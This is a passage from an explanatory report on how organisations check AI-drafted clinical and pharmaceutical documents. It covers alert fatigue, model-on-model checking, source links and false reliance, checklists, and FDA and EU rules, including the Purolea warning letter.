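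A checker that finds fewer errors can therefore be better. Suppose the organisation adjusts the checker to raise fewer alerts, so that sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity rises to 98%. It now raises about 34 alerts, of which 14 are correct. A reviewer who investigates all 34 catches 14 errors, five more than the tired reviewer caught with the more sensitive checker. These numbers are invented, and an organisation would have to find out how its own reviewers respond.

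Alerts can be worth having even if most are wrong, as long as reviewers keep checking them. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, 116 alerts take about 19 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to read all 1,000 documents for an hour each. But the organisation can save this time only if it can accept missing the two serious errors in documents with no alert.

Penda spent much of its development time on this trade-off. In early tests, the model raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but clinicians didn't have time to fill, so the developers made it more lenient. It also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In one version, acknowledging a red alert started a new check, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Some complaints remained in the final survey. One clinician said the tool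 gave a red alert for injections even when the note recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

False alarms aren't the only reason clinicians ignore alerts. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who never saw them. Penda reviewed the alerts and thought they were generally good. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored them because they didn't know how important the alerts were, and early technical faults kept some alerts from appearing reliably. After the coaching began, the rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who didn't see the alerts.

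That fall is encouraging, but a clinician can clear a red alert either by treating the patient differently or by changing the note until the model stops flagging it, and changing the note is quicker. Once managers rank people by unresolved alerts, the count becomes a less reliable measure of care.

### Can one model check another?

In the Kenyan clinics, a model checked people's work. Having one model check another's draft is cheaper, but it works only if the second model can find the first one's errors.

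The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues offers some indirect evidence about how similarly models judge a text. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the same kind of notes as the doctors did. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13% according to the doctors' ratings, and by 22% and 19% according to the models'. It reduced history-taking errors by 32% according to the doctors' ratings and by about 46% according to both models'.

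Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to write notes that met one language model's criteria, and that another model would therefore rate highly. If so, a second model from the same developer would overrate text that the first had shaped. But the doctors' ratings were also noisy, and random rating errors make a real difference look smaller. The models agreed with the doctors slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other, which fits this second explanation, but the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

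It also can't show how often two models miss the same errors, because people wrote the notes. There are good reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Any gaps in the source affect both models, and because models learn from similar text, they are likely to have learned some of the same errors about medicine or law. A draft can also bias the model checking it towards the draft's conclusions, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and AI Consult sometimes endorsed a clinician's mistake.

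An organisation can measure how much a checker's blind spots overlap with those of a drafting model. Suppose the checker finds 80% of the errors in human drafts but only 50 of the 100 errors in the model's drafts. If the two sets of errors are equally serious and of similar kinds, the gap suggests that the checker shares some of the model's blind spots. The checker's 80% rate on human drafts is a poor guide to how well it would do on that model's drafts.

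Having the checker extract the important facts from the original sources before it sees the draft, and only then compare its list with the draft, should reduce the overlap. This removes the draft's influence on what the checker looks for. It won't correct false information that both models have learned, but using a model from another developer may help with that.

For fixed requirements, ordinary software may be a better second checker than another LLM. Before it had AI Consult, Penda used simple decision trees to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year, although Penda was also making other improvements. The rules covered too few situations to catch most diagnostic errors. But a master production record has a fixed list of required contents, so a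 program can check for a missing yield limit without an LLM's tendency to accept plausible text.

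## What makes a human check more reliable?

Organisations can make several changes to how people review AI drafts, and each helps with some kinds of error but not others. The best-studied change, linking every statement to its source, saves time but may also make a wrong statement more convincing. The case for most of the other changes rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

### Source links

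A source link connects a statement in a draft to the passage or record said to support it. A reviewer can open the source with one click instead of searching hundreds of pages, so they can check more statements in the same time.

Tools with source links can save time. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a tool at Duke Health that searches a patient's record, writes an answer and links every claim to the original entry. Twenty clinicians and other staff completed five tasks with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. Tasks took about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, and senior physicians who didn't know which answers came from Scout-assisted tasks scored both sets similarly for quality. But Scout also did the searching and writing, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the links. The trial didn't measure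 how many of Scout's errors the staff caught.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what doctors do with the linked passages. Their system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches skin disease guidelines and a textbook and gives the ten most relevant passages to a model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first chose an answer unaided. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own.

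The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying it.

An average like this mixes two kinds of behaviour, so Chanda and colleagues measured each separately. *Adoption of correct advice* (they call it relative AI reliance) is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. *Resistance to wrong advice* (relative self-reliance) is how often physicians kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. In the study, both were about 64%, but they varied a lot depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

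| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases and kept it in the other 8 (35%). The percentages for resistance are imprecise because they rest on only 25 and 23 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%.

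The study also can't show that the citations caused the physicians to give in, because it didn't randomise which answers seemed well supported and had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have read the passages more generously.

Some randomised evidence points the same way. *HoT* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Some students saw highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question, and others saw the same answers without highlights. Students with highlights took less time per answer (47 seconds, compared with 62) and recognised more of the right answers (84%, compared with 79%), but they recognised fewer of the wrong ones (55%, compared with 72%).

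Based on these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy if more than about three quarters of the answers are right. Most current models would easily exceed that threshold, but students would still accept 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them. For a regulated document, the share of wrong answers accepted matters more than overall accuracy. The size of the effect may not carry over, because students solving puzzles are very different from experts reading a toxicology report.

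Looking up sources before answering can also make the model more accurate, which would lower E in the formula for residual errors even if the links lowered d. In the CORA study, looking up sources raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but that of GPT-5 only from 92.7% to 93.0%. A strong model's draft may therefore gain little accuracy to offset less critical reading.

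A link can also be false. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model missed all 40 cells with swapped entries, and cited page numbers as evidence that the entries were correct. A reviewer who saw the page numbers but didn't open the pages would have been falsely reassured.

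Even when a passage is real, a reviewer may miss other relevant evidence because the model chose what to show. For *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models reason about hospital records, two clinicians reviewed verdicts using evidence that models had selected. The paper concedes that this review was not truly independent. Each clinician agreed more closely with the model-assisted verdicts (kappa 0.87 and 0.81) than with the other clinician (0.69). Good verdicts could explain this, but people who see only the evidence selected for a verdict are likely to agree with it whether or not it is right.

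### Checking claim by claim

Reviewers who read a draft from start to finish can miss a wrong sentence. To prevent this, they can split the draft into single statements and judge each one separately. Clinicians who labelled data for *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text against health records, marked a claim "supported" only if the record fully supported it, "not supported" if the record contradicted it or supported only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record didn't mention it. A sentence with the right drug but the wrong dose would therefore be marked "not supported".

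The method can still go wrong if the reviewer stops at the first passage that fits. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in clinical use, describes a consultation in which a clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly withdrew it. Two of the scribes recorded the treatment as given. A reviewer who read only as far as the proposal would miss the withdrawal and mark the claim as supported.

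Checking every claim takes time, even with good software. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports with each section of text beside its matching chart. They found the information more easily, but the review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no difference from working by hand.

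Long sources also lead checkers to report errors that aren't there. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had people mark errors in short summaries. When experts examined a sample of the marks, they found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. A reviewer who deletes such statements removes correct information from the document.

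Reviewers can save time by concentrating on claims that AI checkers disagree about. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system whose checker had accepted thousands of claims. Experts reviewed 100 of them and found five errors. Claims that a second model disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% of claims chosen at random. These rates fit three errors among 11 disputed claims and two among the other 89, so disagreement is a good guide to where to look first, but reviewers who skipped the rest would have missed errors. The errors were small, and a person might easily miss them. One gave a heart rate threshold of 175 beats a minute where the guideline gives 170. At Duke, by contrast, a manual review found that most of the claims an AI judge had flagged as errors were correct.

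None of these studies compared reviewers who checked claim by claim with reviewers who read normally, so they don't show how much the method raises the detection rate.

### Judging before reading the draft

Reviewers who form a view of the case before reading the draft have something to compare it with. In his review, Sánchez suggests that clinicians form hypotheses before consulting the AI system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. He presents this as a framework, not a finding.

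In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's analysis made no significant difference to overall scores. It took 92 seconds longer per case when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The CORA study shows that recording an answer before seeing the AI's isn't enough. Every physician did this, and they still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. But the recorded answer makes such a reversal visible, so an organisation could ask for a reason before anyone changes it. Chanda and colleagues suggest requiring an explicit check at this point, but they haven't tested it.

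People may resist measures that deliberately slow them down, such as asking them why an AI suggestion might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research on these measures and describes an earlier experiment in which the ones that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating.

Writing a complete independent version of a long document would use up most of the time that the AI draft saves. A toxicologist could instead spend ten minutes reading the study reports' conclusions and listing, in order of importance, the findings that the summary must contain. This list would be most useful for catching omissions and wrong emphasis. It wouldn't help with checking one laboratory value among hundreds, because nobody has a prior opinion about what that value should be.

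### Checklists of required content

Remedies that start from the draft are weakest at catching omissions, because a sentence the model never wrote has no link or claim to check. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information remains the biggest problem with AI summaries of patient records. A checklist makes the reviewer look for missing items by including questions such as "Which test results are still outstanding?"

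Reviewers need specific questions. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of discharge documents for patients, includes a form with seven categories of error. Under omissions, physicians look for missing treatment instructions, side-effect warnings and follow-up appointments. These prompts are much more useful than a box labelled "complete". In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), the residents who edited hospital-stay summaries had a general standard (complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations), and they still missed some confabulations.

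The protocol has no results yet, and in the residents' study everyone edited to the same standard, so neither shows how many more omissions a reviewer finds with a list. But the effect wouldn't have to be large to be worthwhile. In the earlier example with five fabrications and 15 omissions, reviewers found 80% of the fabrications and 20% of the omissions. Raising the share of omissions found to 40% would remove three more errors, while finding every fabrication would remove only one more.

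A checklist protects only against the omissions its writer thought of. Reviewers can also tick an item because the heading is there, without checking the text under it. Items that require the reviewer to copy out a value or a date are harder to complete without reading the content, but they take longer.

### Marking uncertain passages

Software can mark the passages most likely to be wrong so that reviewers can focus on them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy score based on ratings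 from three models from different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the NEJM AI trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, though they used an older model. The gain from the cues is the most direct evidence that a change to the screen can help people resist wrong advice. The cue trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes naturally.

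A simpler technique is to have one model answer the same question several times and mark whatever changes. In *SpanUQ* (2026), people checked 2,000 passages from a model's answers. Of the 291 that the software had marked as uncertain, 77.7% were wrong, which is a very good rate for a warning system. But 8.6% of the unmarked passages were wrong too, because the model had repeated the same false claim every time. There were about 226 errors in marked passages and 147 in unmarked ones, so someone who checked only the marked passages would miss 39% of the errors, as well as anything the model had left out.

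### Taking critical fields from verified records

Software can copy some content, such as the allergy list, the doses and the patient's identity number, from the record into fixed fields that the model can't change. This keeps the model from inventing or misreading these details, as in the Taiwanese system that now displays vital signs directly. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often revise this kind of content, including names, medicine doses and the details of tests.

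Giving a model the right data does not guarantee that it will report the data clearly. The AI reports in the Spanish comparison were vague about allergies even though the source data included structured allergy fields. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues argue that better prompts alone can't solve this. They suggest using either verified fields or a warning that a physician still has to confirm the information, but they tested neither option.

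A copied field is only as accurate as the record it comes from. If the software copies a dose from the list of medicines at admission, it will miss any change the hospital has made since. An empty allergy field can mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, so the document should say "not recorded" unless someone has confirmed there are none. Readers may also trust copied fields more than the rest of the document, which makes mistakes in the record harder to catch.

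### Limiting how much one person checks

All these remedies depend on a person who is still paying attention. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. This is a general finding about clinicians, so we can't infer from it how many AI drafts a person can check well in a day.

Limiting how many documents each reviewer checks in a day could reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 documents a day, with ten errors in the first 20 and ten in the last 20. They find 70% of the errors in the first 20 but only 50% in the last 20, so they miss eight in total. If an equally fresh colleague checks the last 20 and also finds 70%, the two reviewers miss only six. The total reviewing time is the same, but the organisation needs a second qualified person. The limit gains nothing if the detection rate doesn't fall during the day, so it is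 worth measuring that rate before setting a limit.

### One discharge summary, checked six ways

Some tools already combine several of these remedies. In a hospital pilot, a Stanford Medicine tool cross-checked its drafts and added citations. According to TechTarget, physicians used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that errors were rare and that the tool saved less time than the physicians thought. Missing details remained the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covered 100 hospital stays, AI-written narratives averaged 0.84 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, but one scored at least 4. A reviewer is therefore looking for a few serious errors in mostly sound text.

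The following draft is invented and has far more errors than usual, so that each remedy has something to find:

> An 81-year-old woman was admitted with pneumonia, treated with doxycycline and improved within three days. She has no known allergies. She received intravenous furosemide on the first day. Her kidney function was stable. She goes home on apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Her family doctor should review her in two weeks.

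The patient is allergic to penicillin. A doctor ordered furosemide but cancelled it before anyone gave it. Her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rose by 40%. The hospital halved her dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to 2.5 mg. The discharge plan asks for a review after one week. A scan showed a small lung nodule, and the radiologist advised a repeat scan in three months. The times in the table are assumptions.

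| Error in the draft | What catches it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| "No known allergies" | Verified allergy field | None, once built |
| Old apixaban dose | Verified field from the discharge prescription | None, once built |
| Review in two weeks | Source link to the discharge plan | 15 seconds |
| Furosemide recorded as given | Claim-by-claim check, including the record of medicines given | 3 minutes |
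| Kidney function "stable" | Doctor's own notes, made before opening the draft | 1 minute |
| Lung nodule missing | Checklist item on findings that need follow-up | 1 minute |

A source link wouldn't have revealed the furosemide error, because it would probably have led to the original order. It might not have revealed the kidney error either, if it opened the normal result from the first day. The claim-by-claim check allows 30 seconds for each of the six statements outside the verified fields. It would also reveal the wrong review date, and the kidney error if the doctor looked at all the results.

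Marking uncertain sentences could shorten that check. Suppose the software marks the furosemide sentence, which contains an error, and the doxycycline sentence, which is correct. The doctor could check just these two in one minute and find the error, but would have to rely on the other remedies for the unmarked sentences.

The checks in the table take five and a quarter minutes in total. If the doctor needs 15 minutes to write such a summary and two to read the draft, the checks reduce the time saved from 13 minutes to just under eight. A doctor with only two minutes to spare should make notes before opening the draft and then use the checklist. Along with the verified fields, these two steps would deal with the allergy, the apixaban dose, the kidney function and the nodule, but the furosemide and the review date would still be wrong.

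A limit on workload affects whether the doctor does the checks at all, though it doesn't catch any particular error here. The checks add just over an hour on a day with 12 discharges. If the ward's schedule has no room for that hour, the doctor will probably skip some checks on the later summaries.

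## What do medicines and health regulators require?

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI. According to Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is probably the first enforcement action to cite the misuse of AI as a breach of the manufacturing rules.

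According to that section, Purolea had not reviewed the AI-generated documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the right quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

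### The two rules behind the AI findings

The FDA based the first finding on 21 CFR 211.22(c), a federal manufacturing rule from 1978. The rule makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It applies no matter who wrote the document, so a procedure written by an AI agent needs the same approval as one written by a chemist.

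The second finding rests on 21 CFR 211.100, which requires manufacturers to have written production procedures "designed to assure" the quality of the drug. The departments concerned draft, review and approve these procedures, and then the quality unit reviews and approves them. The rule doesn't contain the words "process validation". The FDA explained in its 2011 guidance that it derives this requirement from the phrase about assuring quality. Somebody who compared Purolea's documents with the text of the rule could therefore have missed the requirement, as the agent did. PharmTech (2026) concludes from the case that a company can't delegate process validation to software. A model could help write the validation plan, but somebody still has to run the process and test what it produces.

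Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This requirement is broader than 211.22(c), which covers only procedures and specifications. Taken literally, it includes the agent's answer to a question about which tests the law requires. The broader requirement makes sense given what went wrong, but clearance only helps if the reviewer already knows the answer.

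### How much can one letter establish?

Purolea had many problems unrelated to AI. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outside. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It didn't adequately test its ingredients, including some at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people in several countries. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considers its shingles and genital herpes products to be unapproved new drugs.

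*What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech* (Nichols, 2026) argues that Purolea's underlying failure was its lack of a functioning quality unit, not its use of AI to fill the gap. Nichols works for a company that sells quality-management software, but the argument is mostly right. The FDA would very likely have written to Purolea about the insects and the missing tests even if the company had not used AI, and a quality unit that lets unreviewed batch records through is unlikely to review AI drafts.

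Still, the letter shows that the FDA treats unreviewed AI documents as a violation of existing rules and doesn't excuse a company because its AI agent didn't mention a requirement. The agency has not banned AI drafting, since it told Purolea under what condition the company could use AI in future. An attorney interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also thought that the agency was not against AI.

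The letter provides almost no evidence about the quality of AI drafts. The FDA did not identify a wrong sentence in any of Purolea's documents, and even a flawless procedure would have broken the rule if the quality unit never approved it. A warning letter is also the agency's view of one company, and no court had to agree with it. Because Purolea skipped the review, the FDA had no reason to explain how thorough a review has to be.

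### A stricter rule in Europe?

European regulators may restrict the same kind of drafting more tightly. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of authorities that inspect drug factories, proposed a new AI annex to their manufacturing guidelines. *Annex 22* covers "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, companies should use only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and LLMs from these applications. Companies may use them for non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose.

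It isn't clear whether drafting a master production record would count as critical. The draft's examples are models that predict or classify data, for instance to accept or reject a product, not models that write. The record could be seen as affecting quality directly, because operators follow it, or only indirectly, because the quality unit approves it before anyone uses it. If the effect is direct, a company could not use an LLM to write the record even if its reviewers were excellent, although the FDA would allow this. A manufacturer that supplies both markets would then have to follow the stricter rule or keep two processes.

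The draft also contains the most specific provisions on human review in any of these texts. If a model only advises a human operator, and the company has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason, the company should monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. It should also keep records, and in some cases people may have to review every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari says he thinks monitoring the person is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently.

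Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations, incidents in which a factory departs from its procedures, by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the team compared several months of results, they noticed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The client had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site but none from this site, which did packaging. The model gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk. Reviewing each output more carefully might not have revealed the pattern, because the reviewers saw one plausible classification at a time.

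Another provision, headed "No decrease", would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company would first have to measure how well its people do the job now, which few of the studies discussed earlier did for document review. But the provision is meant for the models that the draft allows in critical applications. For an LLM in non-critical work, a company may only "consider" the annex's principles where they apply, so the draft's strictest performance standard doesn't clearly bind anyone who drafts documents with an LLM.

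All of this could change, because the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year, according to the notes of a February meeting between EU regulators and drug companies (EMA, 2026). Many respondents wanted regulators to permit generative AI, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July to help decide whether and how to do so. EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do) prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether adding human oversight is enough to ensure accuracy. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

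### Do the rules on AI evidence cover drafting?

For drug applications, the most detailed US text is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance from January 2025. It concerns a model's "credibility", which FDA defines as trust, based on evidence, in how the model performs in a particular role. A company first defines the question the model will help answer, the model's role and the risk if it is wrong. It then plans how to show that the model is good enough, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The riskier the use, the stronger the evidence should be. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still referred to the guidance as a draft in June 2026, and even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

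The FDA's guidance probably doesn't cover companies that only want help with writing. It excludes uses of AI for "operational efficiencies" and gives "drafting/writing a regulatory submission" as an example. However, the exclusion covers only uses that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. An LLM that summarises a finished animal study doesn't change the study's results, which is a good reason to exclude it. But a wrong NOAEL (the highest dose with no observed adverse effects) in the summary could still put volunteers at risk, and the drafting would then have affected patient safety.

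The FDA presumably didn't intend to require a credibility assessment for every AI-drafted paragraph, because then the example would exclude almost nothing. A more workable boundary is whether the model only reports what the studies found or produces new information that the FDA will rely on. For instance, copying a NOAEL from a study report is drafting, but deciding which liver changes the drug caused and deriving the NOAEL from that is analysis. The same prompt can make a model do both, and the company may not notice when the model moves from drafting to analysis. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

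EU regulators have not yet decided which uses of generative AI are acceptable in submissions. When the companies asked about this at the February meeting, and whether they would have to disclose AI-generated content, the regulators replied that they had no current position, that very detailed rules might not be feasible, and that the companies were ultimately responsible. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists drafting submissions and answering queries among the uses of generative AI that companies have already discussed with regulators. The notes of a later meeting in June (EMA, 2026) give 2027 as the target for guidance on AI in clinical development.

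The FDA and EMA agree on some general principles. On 14 January 2026 they published ten, listed in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. One, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Global regulators set out principles for safe AI across the medicines lifecycle*, is that validation and oversight should be proportionate to the risk of the particular use. Another is that companies should test how people and AI perform together. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* describes the principles as something companies "can consider", and McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal guidance. pharmaphorum's *EMA and FDA agree 'principles' for AI in drug development* therefore goes too far in reporting that such tests "will be required".

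The principles also concern AI that generates or analyses evidence, so they may not cover plain drafting either. Testing people and AI together is still the right approach for document work. A company following it would measure how many errors remain after its own toxicologists have reviewed the model's drafts, instead of relying on the model's score when tested alone.

### What an electronic signature has to show

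The FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, date from 1997 and apply whether or not a company uses AI. They allow electronic signatures to replace the handwritten ones that other rules require, such as the two on a master production record. Each signature must belong to one individual, and the document must show that person's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, for example authorship, review or approval. Companies must have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign.

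The stated meaning of a signature is useful when a model has written the text. If the first signatory only read the draft, "review" is accurate, while "authorship" overstates how much thought a person put into the document. Recording that a model drafted the text would be even more accurate. Part 11 doesn't require this and doesn't mention prompts or model versions, so each company has to decide whether to keep them.

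Part 11 also requires an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would not normally enforce this requirement, although other rules may still require a company to keep such a log. The log can show that a reviewer changed three words in a 60-page procedure, but it doesn't have to show which pages the reviewer read. If a reviewer signs without changing anything, the time of the signature may be the only evidence in the log of whether they read the procedure.

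### Levels of oversight in drug-safety monitoring

Once a drug is on the market, its manufacturer must collect reports of suspected side effects, write up individual cases and pass them on to regulators. This work is called pharmacovigilance, and LLMs are attractive for it because it is repetitive. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body whose working groups include regulators and drug companies, published a report on AI in pharmacovigilance in 2025. EU regulators regard the report, which isn't law, as an important foundation for their own guidance. They plan to consult on that guidance in spring 2027.

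The CIOMS report uses three terms for human oversight that an EU expert group defined in its 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision, for example by checking each AI-written case summary before it goes to a regulator. With a *human on the loop*, the system handles cases by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. A *human in command* oversees the whole activity and decides when and how to use the system, including whether to switch it off. These can be combined, and the choice among them should depend on the risk. A company might have people check every report of a death but only monitor the system's handling of duplicate reports of mild headaches.

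These terms describe when a person can intervene, but they don't measure how much safety the person adds. In an invented example, a model makes errors in 50 of 1,000 case summaries. If tired staff check every summary and find 20% of the errors, 40 remain. If staff check only the 200 summaries most likely to be wrong, which contain 30 of the errors, and find 80% of those, 26 remain. The second arrangement leaves fewer errors even though it looks like less oversight, but this result depends on being able to identify the summaries most likely to be wrong.

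### When does clinical software become a medical device?

The rules above cover drug companies. Clinicians who write notes and patient messages answer mainly to their employers and professional bodies, but device regulators may get involved if the software does more than write down what was said.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and be intended to support a health professional's decisions. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It advises developers to meet the last condition by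 describing in plain language how the software reaches a recommendation and what data it is based on. The FDA doesn't expect professionals to be able to do this review when a decision is urgent.

A tool that turns a conversation into a note normally makes no recommendation, so this question arises only if the tool also suggests a diagnosis or treatment. The question can also arise for a tool that drafts replies to patients, because the same tool may write administrative messages, such as "your appointment is on Tuesday", and medical advice, such as "try eating smaller meals".

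The condition concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends. It doesn't require proof that clinicians review the basis or catch mistakes when they do. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians could read the passages behind each answer, which is roughly the kind of review the law describes, but they often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

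### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

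Few tools for drafting health documents are likely to be high-risk under the Act. A system can qualify either because it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside body's approval before sale, or because the Act lists its use. The listed health-related uses include triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and setting health insurance premiums. A tool that recommends treatment may well be a medical device, but one that drafts a discharge summary from the record often isn't. Most uses of AI in drug development will also fall outside the high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

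The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices, but the EU postponed them in 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, makers of AI medical devices must still follow the existing device rules. A separate duty to ensure staff know enough about AI took effect in February 2025 and covered far more than high-risk systems.

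Article 14 goes further than most of these texts because it deals with how people respond to a machine. But awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since even the trained physicians in the NEJM AI trial did worse when given flawed advice. The Act is stricter about biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for health.

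### Regulators use language models too

The FDA introduced Elsa, an LLM tool for its staff, in June 2025. The agency said they could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and speed up the review of trial protocols. The following month, CNN reported that staff had seen Elsa cite studies that didn't exist. The FDA's head of AI told CNN that Elsa could hallucinate like other LLMs. CNN's report is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how often Elsa makes things up now.

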